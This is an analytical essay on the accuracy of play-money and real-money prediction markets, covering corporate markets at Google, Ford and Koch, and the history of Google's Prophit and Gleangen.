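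The top row of the table may matter most to an organisation starting from nothing. A plain average did much worse than the price, and the formula's settings came from an earlier year of the tournament. Trading weights forecasts without any such history. A new poll won't have those settings at first, but it can drop old forecasts from the start, which closes more than half of the gap.

Both of those studies used the continuous double auction. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that this choice explains much of the polls' success. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a double auction or to a market with Hanson's automated market maker. On 147 questions, the market maker scored better, 0.211 against 0.245 on the same doubled scale. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. The following year, the researchers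 compared the market maker with team polls on 136 questions, and the polls' small lead was no longer significant.

Selecting the forecasters made a bigger difference. Groups of 122 and 139 superforecasters beat ordinary groups of more than 400 in both markets and polls, with scores about 21% lower. The superforecasters mostly chose their system or stayed in the one they knew, so comparing markets with polls among them is not a properly randomized experiment.

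One result in Atanasov and colleagues weakens the theoretical case for play money. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and their rank in the next was 0.38 for polls and 0.20 for markets. A single large bet can decide whether a trader has a good or bad year, so point totals are a rather noisy measure of skill. Play-money markets do give influence to people who have been right, but some of them were right by luck.

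### Hypermind's twelve years

Servan-Schreiber launched Hypermind, a play-money site, in 2014. His July 2026 accuracy report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, covers 1,141 markets that had resolved since the site opened and nearly a million trades, mostly on politics and geopolitics. He has an interest in the answer, because he founded or co-founded both of the play-money sites that feature most in this debate and makes his living from such markets. But he published the trading data, so others can check his arithmetic.

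Hypermind follows the theory more strictly than NewsFutures did. Everyone starts with the same balance and nobody gets a refill, so poor forecasters drop out. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their profits.

Taken alone, Hypermind's record is good. Its scores were about 46% lower (better) than those of a forecaster who gave every possible outcome an equal chance. On its yes/no markets, 62% of which resolved "no", the prices had a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.38 for someone who always answered "no" with certainty.

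The comparison with the two big real-money exchanges is much shakier:

| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets in the Brier comparison | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Brier score, each site's own topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Average calibration error, percentage points | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The three sites mostly listed different questions. Servan-Schreiber wrote that they had very few identical markets, that the markets covered different years and durations, and that the scores were only suggestive. The figures for Polymarket and Kalshi come from markets that had close counterparts on other sites, while Hypermind's figure comes from its entire history. Adjusting for topic helps a little, but it doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones, since a one-sided election and a very close one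 both count as politics. The samples are also small. Economic questions made up 7% of Kalshi's set, or about 13 markets, but carry a fifth of the weight after the adjustment.

The calibration figures draw on far more markets, but they can't show which site's prices are more informative. About 88% of the Kalshi contracts in that comparison were priced between 45% and 50%, most of them on short-term events that are close to coin tosses, which traders can price accurately without any insight. The report claims parity in its title, and its closing pages call the results "strong evidence" that accuracy does not require real stakes. The data show that a play-money site can run for twelve years with well-calibrated and informative prices, but they leave open whether Polymarket's traders would have done better on Hypermind's questions.

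Servan-Schreiber has compared sites on the same questions once, in a Bloomberg Opinion article. He reported that Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money sites, on four events of 2016 and 2017: the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. He picked those events because they had shocked people, so a site that was just less sure of the favourites would have scored well on most of them, even if its traders knew no more than those on the other sites.

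### Matched questions since 2024

The pseudonymous developer wasabipesto built the most useful public tool for this problem. In *Calibration City*, an account of the project, wasabipesto explained that an overall score for each platform would be misleading because the platforms forecast such different things. The replacement, Brier.fyi, links markets on the same event and scores them against each other. By 2025 it had linked 931 markets from Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money; Manifold, which used play money; and Metaculus, a prediction poll that awards reputation points.

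Kalshi came first by a few per cent, but no platform won on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, while Metaculus was best on science. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold and one of the project's donors, wrote that he was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked. The ranking is evidence that real money predicts better than play money, though Metaculus's result on science suggests that cash is not essential. Manifold also let anyone open a market on anything, which probably spread its traders' attention more thinly.

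In 2025 an undergraduate announced a thesis that would be a cleaner test of Manifold alone against Polymarket, comparing at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria. Traders on the Manifold market *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* (2025) put the chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate at 44%. It is unclear how the test came out.

Crane and Strumpf (2026) made a much stronger claim for real money in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. Using data supplied by Kalshi, they scored forecasters of the 2024 US election day by day over the same period, with lower scores being better. On the national race, real-money markets without a tight limit on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and the leading poll-based models scored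 between 0.241 and 0.252.

Crane and Strumpf attribute the difference to traders motivated by profit. On Kalshi, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. On this view, a cap on stakes stops the serious traders from correcting the others. Servan-Schreiber argues nearly the opposite, that equal starting balances are an advantage.

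But the national race is one event. A steady price of 59% for Trump would earn a Brier score of about 0.17 and a steady 50% would earn 0.25, so the gap between markets and models comes from roughly nine percentage points on one outcome. If Harris had won, the models would have scored better. The seven battleground states add little evidence, since Trump won all of them.

Another measure reverses the ranking of PredictIt, the capped site. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 campaign, in which PredictIt's prices favored the correct outcome more often than Kalshi's (78%) or Polymarket's (67%). Critics object that this measure does not account for how confident a correct forecast was. The sites also listed different contracts.

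Neither analysis included a play-money market, so they bear on the question only indirectly. The most relevant result for a small organisation may be that Kalshi, despite using real money, did worse than the FiveThirtyEight polling model on races that few people traded. Crane and Strumpf found that on 24 House of Representatives races that drew under $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 and FiveThirtyEight 0.192, where lower is better.

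### Which questions, and whose company

The evidence that play money predicts as well as real money is strongest for popular team sports, where two studies found no difference and public odds give everyone the same starting point. Even in sports, play-money markets probably need a decent number of traders to keep up, since real-money exchanges do well on sport at Brier.fyi. For films, play money did at least as well as a small cash market of students and staff, but that doesn't show how it would do against a large one.

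The evidence on politics and world events conflicts. Hypermind has a long record, but tests that compared play money and real money on the same questions tend to favour real money, though they used modest samples or a single site. The case for real money is fairly strong for share prices. When an outcome is many months away, the choice between play and real money may matter less than the choice between a market and a poll, because polls did better than play-money prices at that range.

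A company market differs from all of these. Football fans on NewsFutures had all read the same injury reports, so the market mostly had to weigh opinions about shared facts. In a company, only two engineers may know the decisive fact, and the market works only if they trade. Hewlett-Packard's sales markets had between 7 and 26 traders, compared with about 100 for an ordinary football game on NewsFutures. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that early prices in thinly traded markets with many months to run were no better than the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general.

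Sorting good forecasters from bad also takes time that companies rarely allow. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting balance over more than two years, and Hypermind's veterans have had twelve years, whereas Google's traders started over every quarter. Employees, unlike fans, also often have careers that depend on the result.

These results don't show that cash would fix a company market, where the firm would hand out the stakes, as the Iowa organisers did with their students, and the sums would be small. There is stronger evidence that the trading mechanism and the participants matter. A market maker helps when there are few traders, and asking each trader for a probability adds information that the price misses. Dana and colleagues also cite experiments by Healy and colleagues in which repeated polling beat markets when there were few participants and the information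 was complex, as in many company forecasts.

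## How accurate the markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries were

Much of the evidence on employees forecasting for their own company comes from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines crude oil and makes chemicals, building materials and synthetic fibres. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed nearly 93,000 trades from markets that the firms had started for their own purposes. These markets were much larger than Hewlett-Packard's. Cowgill helped to found Google's market while working there and received financial support afterwards, and Zitzewitz spent part of 2008 at Google as a visiting scientist.

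*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covered Google alone. A draft on all three firms followed in 2013, and the Review of Economic Studies published Cowgill and Zitzewitz's final version in 2015, with Koch as the anonymous "Firm X". The published introduction, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), gives the same main result for Ford as the draft. The 2013 abstract reported an optimism bias at Google and Ford, but the 2015 abstract named only Google. The detailed figures below come from the 2013 draft unless otherwise noted.

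### Three designs

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could trade | All staff | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 hand-picked staff |
| Main subjects | The company's quarterly goals | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
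| Mechanism | Continuous double auction | Market maker | Market maker |
| Rewards | $10,000 a quarter in raffle prizes | Raffle of several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google sets measurable goals every quarter, such as a target number of Gmail users or a launch date, and the markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide goals. The organisers left out the goals that most affected the share price, such as advertising revenue. A question about a quantity usually had five contracts, each on a different range, while a question about a deadline had two.

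A third of Google's markets were for fun, on subjects such as petrol prices or the quality of a new Star Wars film. The 2008 paper found that trading in these markets rose and fell with trading in the serious ones, which suggests that they did not draw people away, though it may only mean that the same people logged in when they had a quiet day.

Fewer than a quarter of the 6,425 Google employees with an account ever traded, and those who did were more likely than their colleagues to be programmers or to subscribe to mailing lists about investing or poker. One employee wrote a trading program that took part in about half of all trades. People prefer buying to selling, so the prices of all the possible outcomes sometimes added up to more than 100%, as they had in Hewlett-Packard's markets. Many of the program's trades exploited this by selling one contract of each outcome and keeping the difference.

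Ford's sales markets used a single contract that paid in proportion to a model's sales in a given week. Chen and Plott had avoided this design at Hewlett-Packard. Ford's other markets asked whether a possible new feature would interest enough people in a focus group.

A senior manager in strategic planning created Koch's markets because he thought colleagues were overconfident and hoped trading would teach them to think in probabilities. He invited 58 people, and 57 took part. They made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, but there were so many questions that a typical Koch market had only about nine trades.

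### The comparison with experts

Ford's sales markets had the strongest forecasts to compete with. The company has long employed experts to forecast weekly sales so that it can order parts and plan production without building up stock. The official forecast came out 11 days before the week it covered. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared it with the market price just before its release, for six vehicle models over 13 weeks.

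At Ford, the market's mean squared error was 25.8% lower than the expert's. That makes its typical error about 14% smaller, close to the gain at Hewlett-Packard. Very few traders could have copied the official forecast, because Ford guards it closely. But a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The 78 comparisons also come from only 13 weeks, and a general slump in car sales would affect all six models at once.

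In the draft, the mixture of the two forecasts that would have best fitted actual sales put a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the expert. The expert evidently knew things that the traders did not, so Ford would probably have done better to combine the forecasts than to replace one with the other.

Google and Koch had no official forecasts of the quantities in their markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred experts' forecasts from the way the contracts were set up. Before opening a market on new Gmail users, for example, the organisers asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely. Suppose the manager chose under 8 million, 8–9 million, 9–10 million, 10–11 million and over 11 million. Each range would then have a 20% chance. That makes the chance of fewer than 9 million 40% and the chance of fewer than 10 million 60%, which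 implies a median forecast of about 9.5 million. Koch also ran markets with a single threshold, which an expert set so that the result was equally likely to fall above or below it. The market forecasts came from prices in the first 24 hours of trading, so that traders and experts had roughly the same information.

| | Ford | Google | Koch, several ranges | Koch, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
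| Subject | Weekly sales of six models | Demand for Google's products | Economic figures | Economic figures |
| Rival forecast | Official expert forecast | Taken from the ranges | Taken from the ranges | Taken from the threshold |
| Observations | 78 | 257 | 1,330 | 748 |
| Market's mean squared error divided by expert's | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Probability of such a gap by luck | 0.104 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

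The market was more accurate in all four comparisons, and the statistical evidence is much stronger for Google and Koch than for Ford. But the experts at Google and Koch were weaker competition than Ford's forecasters. Ford's production plans depend on the official forecast, whereas a product manager who draws up ranges is mainly helping colleagues set a question. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledged that these experts may have made less effort. Traders could also see the ranges before they traded, so they started with the expert's opinion and only had to improve on it.

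Google's comparison has a further weakness. Its 257 observations came from 52 markets, or about five per market, so it seems to have scored each contract separately. On that basis, an expert who draws five equally likely ranges has given each one a 20% chance. That forecast is easy to beat, because leaning even slightly towards the right range improves on it. A well-calibrated market would have achieved Google's 27% improvement by giving its favourite range about 62% each time and splitting the rest evenly among the other four. Such a market would be informative, but a manager who planned on its favourite would still be wrong almost four times in ten.

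The same arithmetic applies to Koch's thresholds. If the expert's forecast counts as 50% each time, its Brier score is 0.25, compared with about 0.227 for the market. Football prices on NewsFutures scored slightly better, at 0.219. Koch's traders could also look up much of what they needed, because futures markets already priced crude oil and the Dow Jones index, and economists publish unemployment forecasts. Comparing the market with those sources would have been a harder test.

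The Google comparison covers only markets about demand, which made up a fifth of the total. The deadline markets had no expert benchmark and were the least reliable.

### Optimism about deadlines

To check calibration, Cowgill and Zitzewitz sorted the trades at each firm into 20 price bands and compared each band's average price with how often its contracts paid out. At Google and Koch the two matched closely. Random trading would not have produced this match, because if prices had nothing to do with events, contracts bought at 0.10 would have paid out as often as those bought at 0.90. A blog post on the study, *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015), wrongly objected that it would.

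But the match can hide a serious bias. If employees overestimate the chance that a project will finish on time, the "on time" contract is overpriced and the "late" contract is underpriced by about the same amount. These errors largely cancel out in a chart that pools all contracts by price.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz therefore marked each contract according to whether it paid out on good or bad news for the company, and measured how much money each kind made. At Google, contracts on the best outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points on average. The size of the error depended heavily on the subject:

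| Subject of Google market | Overpricing of the best outcome, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Project deadlines | 24 |
| Product quality | 9 (could be luck) |
| Demand for products | 4 (could be luck) |
| Outside news | −11 (traders were too pessimistic) |

These estimates imply that when an "on time" contract traded at 0.60, the project had only about a 33% chance of finishing on time. A manager who read the price as a probability would have thought the project was more likely than not to finish on time.

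The 2008 paper gives a similar picture of all the two-outcome markets in which one result was clearly better for Google. The better result traded at an average of 46%, and it came true in only about 20% of cases when each trade counts equally. Google advises its staff to set goals that they will meet about 65% of the time. The traders were thus more sceptical than the company's guideline, but still not sceptical enough. (Heavily traded markets count for more in these figures, so they may overstate the failure rate of Google's projects in general.)

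The bias was also worse where people traded more. In the first few trades on a question, good outcomes were priced about right, but by the hundredth trade their prices were roughly 16 points too high. Only 46 of the 157 markets in this part of the analysis had that many trades, so the increase may reflect which projects attracted attention.

### Who was too optimistic

Cowgill and Zitzewitz linked Google's trades to company records of who worked on what to find out whether employees were bidding up their own projects. A project's team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Both groups tended to bet on good outcomes, but the tendency was statistically significant only for the friends. Neither group lost significantly more money than other traders.

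Several findings suggest that much of the optimism was sincere. Newly hired employees, most of them straight from university, were more optimistic than longer-serving ones. They had less reason than the project teams to defend any particular project, and they may not yet have learned that Google's deadlines were targets rather than predictions.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that on the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily movement, contracts on good outcomes traded 3–4 points higher than usual relative to what they eventually paid. Real good news about the company's projects would have justified the higher prices, but the effect disappeared within a day or so, so they attributed it to company-wide mood swings. Manipulation seems an unlikely explanation, since there is no obvious reason to manipulate a forecast mainly after a good day on the stock market.

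The bets on the other side came from people who knew the company well but did not work on the project. Programmers earned higher returns than other employees and tended to trade against pricing errors. This is encouraging for organisations worried about manipulation, because a few enthusiasts give their better-informed colleagues a reason to trade. But in markets on deadlines, those colleagues did not trade enough to correct the price.

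### Neighbours who traded alike

In their 2008 paper, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used Google's seating plans to find out how opinions spread through the company. For each trade, they checked whether the buyer sat closer than the seller to people who already held the contract. Having a colleague ten feet away who had already bet on an outcome made an employee 12–20% more likely to take the same side.

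The effect of proximity was very local. Employees on different floors of one building traded no more alike than employees in different cities, but a five-foot partition between desks did not make trading less similar. People also traded alike if they named each other as professional contacts or shared a native language other than English. Friendship had little effect once the analysis controlled for the other links.

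Trading patterns at Google are good evidence that employees picked up opinions from the people around them, rather than simply being seated with like-minded people. Its American employees moved desks about every 90 days. Their trades resembled those of their current neighbours and of people who had sat near them three months earlier, but not those of people who would become their neighbours three months later.

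Because people who sat near each other shared information, Google's 1,465 traders provided fewer than 1,465 separate opinions. If one engineer hears that a launch is on schedule and tells five people nearby, the price may move as though all six had found this out independently. But conversation is also how some information reaches the people who like to trade. Cowgill and colleagues warned that many of the questions were marginal to the traders' own work, so people may rely less on those sitting nearby when the subject is more important.

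### Why the errors shrank

Google's prices became more accurate over the two and a half years. At the start, the best outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points, but by the end the estimated bias was gone. Early prices were also too far from the expert's ranges, as if traders were overreacting to recent news. That error also shrank over time at Google and in Ford's sales markets.

One explanation is that people learned from experience. Another is that good forecasters stayed and bad ones left. Only 36% of the people who traded at Google in one quarter traded again in the next, and 32% of Ford's traders in a given week were still active three weeks later. Those who had done well were more likely to return. At Google, they also tended to bet against the optimists, and they kept winning.

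The evidence for learning is weaker. Experienced traders at both firms tended to trade against the errors in the prices. But after allowing for past success, the number of past trades had no effect on a person's returns at Google, a small positive effect at Ford and a small negative one at Koch. The crowd therefore seems to have improved mainly because its membership changed, although new employees presumably learned something about deadlines.

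Of the traders active at Koch in a typical month, 97% were still trading two months later, whether or not they had been successful. Their prices showed almost no bias from the start, so there was little to improve. Forecasts on some subjects were off, such as those that were too high for inflation and unemployment and too low for Republican victories in 2010, but the pattern was not much stronger than chance would produce. The manager seems to have achieved by inviting traders what Google achieved by letting most of its traders leave.

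Cowgill and Zitzewitz concluded that prediction markets improve with age, noting that the best-calibrated market, Koch's, had run for almost five years and the worst, Ford's features market, for 15 days. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two markets also differed in their subjects and in how the firms chose traders, and Koch's prices were good long before the market was old. The improvement within Google is better evidence, though it is a single trend over ten quarters.

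### What Ford did with its features market

Focus groups are expensive, and because they are small, their results are partly luck. Ford wanted to supplement them with the opinions of its staff, but people who design cars may not share their customers' tastes. It therefore asked employees to predict what a focus group would say. To give them a reason to answer honestly, it used contracts that paid out if enough members of the group were interested in a car feature at a stated price. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and combined the group's verdict with the market's forecast.

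All 48 contracts opened at 0.50, and prices stayed much too high for features that employees felt lukewarm about. The draft's estimates imply roughly the following:

| Price of a feature's contract | Chance that it passed the focus group |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.60 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 77% |

Thin trading does not explain this, since the features markets averaged about 125 trades each, far more than Koch's, and the error persisted after the hundredth trade. The employees may have misjudged how hard customers would be to please, or how high Ford had set the threshold. Since all 48 markets traded in the same 15 days, one such shared mistake could account for most of the error.

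The prices ranked the features sensibly, since those with higher prices were much more likely to pass. That ranking may be enough for a company deciding which ideas to drop. Because the employees setting the prices were overoptimistic, a feature they priced at 0.40 was almost certainly a bad bet.

Needle (2011), in *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market*, reported that Ford abandoned early work on an in-car vacuum cleaner after its prediction market showed little interest, and dropped a Ford-branded bicycle carrier after "extremely low trading". That phrase could mean a low price or very few trades, and few trades would not show that customers disliked the idea. Ford said the decisions saved time and development costs, but did not say how much.

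Ford's decisions to drop the two ideas are among the clearest cases of a company acting on a prediction market's forecast, though the evidence is Ford's own publicity. It is also unclear whether the market changed the outcome, because both ideas were at an early stage and a focus group might have led Ford to drop them anyway.

After the first 15 days, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the market's own final price instead of the focus group's results. The company could then settle contracts without waiting for customers, but traders now had to predict what other traders would think instead of what customers wanted. If everyone expects the vacuum cleaner contract to finish at 0.80, buying it at 0.70 is profitable even if no customer would pay for a vacuum cleaner. Cowgill and Zitzewitz left these later markets out of their analysis because they could not get the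 matching focus-group results.

### How the Ford and Koch markets ended

Ford built its own prediction market software in 2006 and moved to Inkling's in 2009. *Ford Motor Company Turns to Cloud-Based Prediction Market Software* (Hemsoth, 2011) reports that the old system had taken up a lot of resources. By February 2011, more than 1,300 employees in the United States and Europe were using the new system. Tom Montgomery, a technical expert in Ford's research group, told Needle that it was cheaper and quicker than customer research, and that the traders' comments and arguments were valuable too. In an internal survey, 93% of participants said they had gained from "lessons learned".

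Montgomery, Stieg and colleagues described the project at a computing conference in August 2013, in *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market*. They reported both strong and weak correlations between the forecasts and real results, which fits the contrast between the sales and features markets. Much of their case for the market rested on other benefits, including useful comments from traders and a way for Ford to get round bureaucratic limits and fill gaps in its knowledge. By then, business units in South America had also submitted questions, and the subjects included prices and how many buyers would choose an optional extra.

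Ford had closed its market by the time the Review of Economic Studies published the article in 2015, but it is unclear exactly when or why. Google's closed in 2011, after Schwarz's predecessors there failed to turn it into a public product. A 2015 blog post on the article, *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time*, quotes Cowgill and Zitzewitz as saying that adoption may "depend on factors other than their utility in aggregating information". The post's own explanation is that other forecasters dislike being outperformed. That is possible at Ford, which employed professional forecasters, but there is no direct evidence for it.

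The fate of Koch's market is less certain. It was still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz circulated their draft in September 2013, and the 2015 blog post lists only Google's and Ford's as closed. But *corporate prediction markets aggregate* relays a comment by Hanson that the companies in the study had discontinued their markets, without distinguishing between the three. If Koch's did outlast the others, its purpose may have helped, because a market meant to train managers to think about probabilities can be worth keeping even when nobody needs the forecasts. There is no record of Koch changing a decision because of a market price.

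## Google's two internal markets, 2005 to 2026

Koch's market existed because a senior manager wanted it, whereas Google's was started by lower-ranking employees who hoped to turn it into a public product. In 2004 Bo Cowgill read *The Wisdom of Crowds*, James Surowiecki's popular book on collective judgment, and posted an idea for "Google Decision Markets" on a company message board. Three engineers, Ilya Kirnos, Doug Banks and Piaw Na, offered to help, and Patri Friedman joined a few months later. They didn't need a budget to begin, because Google let its staff spend a fifth of their working hours on projects they chose. Hal Varian, the company's chief economist, pointed them to the design of the Iowa Electronic Markets. They named their market Prophit and opened it to employees in April 2005.

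The fullest account of Prophit is by Schwarz, who built Google's second market, Gleangen, and worked at the company until 2022. He relied on old code, e-mails and what Cowgill told him, so his account is not independent of Cowgill's.

Prophit's prices appeared on the home page of Google's intranet, and in July 2005 Cowgill and Friedman announced the first quarter's winners on stage at the weekly all-staff meeting, beside the co-founder Larry Page. Cowgill soon reported on Google's public blog that more than a thousand employees had bid on 146 events (quoted in IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*). By January 2008 the number of traders had reached only about 1,500, according to Boulton's *Grab Your Goobles at Google* (2008; Goobles were the play money), so most users had evidently tried Prophit early on. Even so, Google officials told IT Business that they knew of no larger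 corporate experiment of the kind (*Google searches for way to improve business decisions*).

### A hire that was six quarters late

For six quarters in a row, Google had set a goal of filling a senior executive post and missed it each time. Traders on Prophit thought Google was very unlikely to meet the next deadline. An executive told a company-wide meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and people laughed. The executives then made what Cowgill called "some hard decisions" and filled the post on time.

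This is the best evidence that anyone at Google acted on a Prophit price, though it rests on an anecdote that Cowgill told Schwarz years later. The forecast can't have surprised many people, since anyone who remembered the six missed deadlines would have expected a seventh. The market added a number that the whole company could see and that no individual had to put their name to.

The people who had bet against the hire lost their points even though they had judged the executives' habits correctly, because the executives read the price and changed those habits. Several programmers raised this objection on the forum Hacker News when Schwarz published his account. A price of 0.10 on something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81, so an accuracy study would rank this forecast among the market's worst, although it was one of the most useful.

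When traders expect managers to react to a price, there may be no accurate price. Suppose the hire has a 10% chance if the executives do nothing and an 80% chance if they step in, and that they step in whenever the price is below 0.30. A price of 0.10 is then too low, because they will step in and raise the chance to 80%, and a price of 0.80 is too high, because they won't and the chance will stay at 10%. Schwarz accepted the point in the forum discussion but answered that forecasts about competitors or regulators avoid the problem, since a company can't easily change what outsiders do.

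### Asking Washington for a regulator

The team regarded the internal Prophit as a test version of an eventual public site. Google often tried products on its own staff before releasing them. US law was the obstacle to a public release, because online gambling was mostly illegal. The law also varied by state, so a public site might have had to satisfy fifty sets of rules.

Prophit's team and Google's lawyers decided to look for a single federal regulator that would take jurisdiction over prediction markets before the states did. They chose the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets and had sent the Iowa markets a letter in 1993 promising not to act against them. In May 2008 the CFTC published its concerns about the overlap between prediction markets and gambling, left room for exemptions and invited comments.

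The same month, 22 economists, including Varian, Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, published a two-page statement in *Science*. They called prediction markets a "potent research tool" and wanted "unnecessary government restrictions" lifted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). Part of their evidence was that markets had improved on "official corporate experts' forecasts of printer sales", which must refer to Hewlett-Packard. In that trial, the market beat the official forecast in six of eight comparisons. This was thin evidence for national policy, although the economists also cited elections and weather.

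Google hired a lobbying firm with good connections at the CFTC, and its rivals Yahoo and Microsoft joined it in backing a single proposal. Cowgill and Kirnos went to Washington in March 2010 to argue for it at the CFTC, the White House and Congress. That was 22 months after the CFTC asked for comments, and Lehman Brothers had since collapsed. Many people blamed the financial crisis on new, poorly supervised products, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened regulation across the financial system. Schwarz's informants at Google agreed that the momentum for their proposal had died by then. Cowgill found it hard to get engineers for the public version or more money for lobbying.

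The strategy eventually worked for another company, Kalshi, which the CFTC approved in November 2020. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts trading on prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025. Google now earns money from the industry by selling advertising. PPC Land's *Polymarket bets briefly invaded Google News and the scam runs deeper* reports that Google opened its advertising to CFTC-regulated prediction markets in January 2026.

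A public Prophit might not have done what the economists hoped. Schwarz calculated in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that about 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports betting. The CFTC's 2008 worry about gambling looks reasonable in hindsight.

### Why Prophit closed

After the public launch was blocked, Cowgill moved to Varian's economics team and looked for another use for the software. Google was building a social network for users in China, where the authorities blocked its main one. The network's engineers used Prophit's trading engine for a forecasting feature, but it did not catch on, and Google later cancelled the network.

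Among the founders, Friedman left in 2008, and Banks and Na left in 2010. Kirnos kept the markets going until the last ones paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill began a doctorate, and in 2012 he wrote to the old group that he regretted the closure: "We should have treated the internal instance as a product in its own right".

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column from December 2021: the founders left and nobody really knew what to do with the thing. The two explanations fit together. Software that a company depends on survives its first engineers because somebody's job is to replace them. Nobody had that job at Prophit, since it was officially a trial run for a product that never came. (Google's own blog has dated the first market to 2005–2007, which is roughly the period covered by Cowgill's research. Kirnos's last markets make 2011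 the better date.)

Varian blamed the subject matter. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that Alexander quoted, he said the events Google most wanted probabilities for were too sensitive to put on a market. If a handful of people know about a possible acquisition, every employee who looks at a price on the deal learns something that could move the shares, and "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". The organisers had left advertising revenue out of Prophit for similar reasons.

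In 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with using company data to bet on Polymarket about which people would rank in Google's 2025 search trends. Google told the Associated Press that he had found the material with a tool open to all employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. The case did not involve an internal market, but an internal market on such rankings would have shown the same information to thousands of people, any of whom could have used it to bet on outside markets.

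Cowgill seems right about the closure. The team had used up its political capital on a public launch, and when the launch failed, the internal market had no separate reason to exist. It is less clear that managers would have used a Prophit built for them. Cowgill told Schwarz that the team had aimed for "as much adoption, buzz, and usage by employees as possible", because that was how Google chose which products to back. He now thought decision-makers needed something more like business software, with consulting for each client. Schwarz set out to build a market for decisions, so Gleangen is a partial test of that view.

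### A trial at Waymo

Schwarz had joined Google in 2014 and read about Prophit. In early 2018 he found Cowgill's e-mail among the old messages and considered a successor that would influence decisions from the start. Cowgill, Friedman and Varian all had reservations, as did the friends whose help he would have needed to persuade Area 120, Google's in-house incubator. He dropped the idea and went to work on systems engineering at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

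Schwarz soon found a use for a market at Waymo. The company measured safety from real driving, simulated driving and models, but its divisions had access to different data and defined the measures differently. Schwarz was working on a measure that estimated the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre. When he asked engineers how much their projects would reduce that chance, their answers varied widely, and the company's priorities depended on such estimates. He built a prototype in which engineers forecast the safety measures, recruited some colleagues and showed the results to every senior manager who would see him.

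In 2015 Larry Page challenged the driverless car project that became Waymo to provide 1,000 rides a week within a year. Five years later it was providing between 50 and 200. Schwarz imagined that a company-wide betting pool would have shown a low chance of success early enough for somebody to step in, as Google executives had done over the late hire. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the hire needed only a decision, which executives could make once they were embarrassed enough, whereas the rides needed technology that did not yet exist. A low price might at least have led Waymo to set a more realistic date.

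One vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions understand each other's safety measures, but he saw this as a problem because his division was trying to restrict that information. Waymo had become more guarded since 2017, when it sued Uber over trade secrets that it said a former engineer had taken. Everyone at Google could see the number of Gmail users that Prophit's traders were forecasting. At Waymo, many of the engineers whose opinions mattered were not allowed to see the figure to be forecast, and they could have roughly estimated it from a price open to the whole company.

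No manager backed the project, and within a year of arriving, Schwarz returned to Google to join a team that forecast the company's supply chain. The trial ended too early to show whether the engineers' forecasts were any good.

### Gleangen

In February 2020, a month into the new job, Schwarz saw a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. In March Alphabet sent its staff home. Employees wanted to know what would happen next and managers could not tell them, so in April Schwarz reopened his prototype to all of Google as Gleangen. The early markets covered when offices would reopen in various countries, when vaccines would arrive and how the company would divide work between home and office. He wrote that the markets several times gave a high probability to a policy long before Google adopted it.

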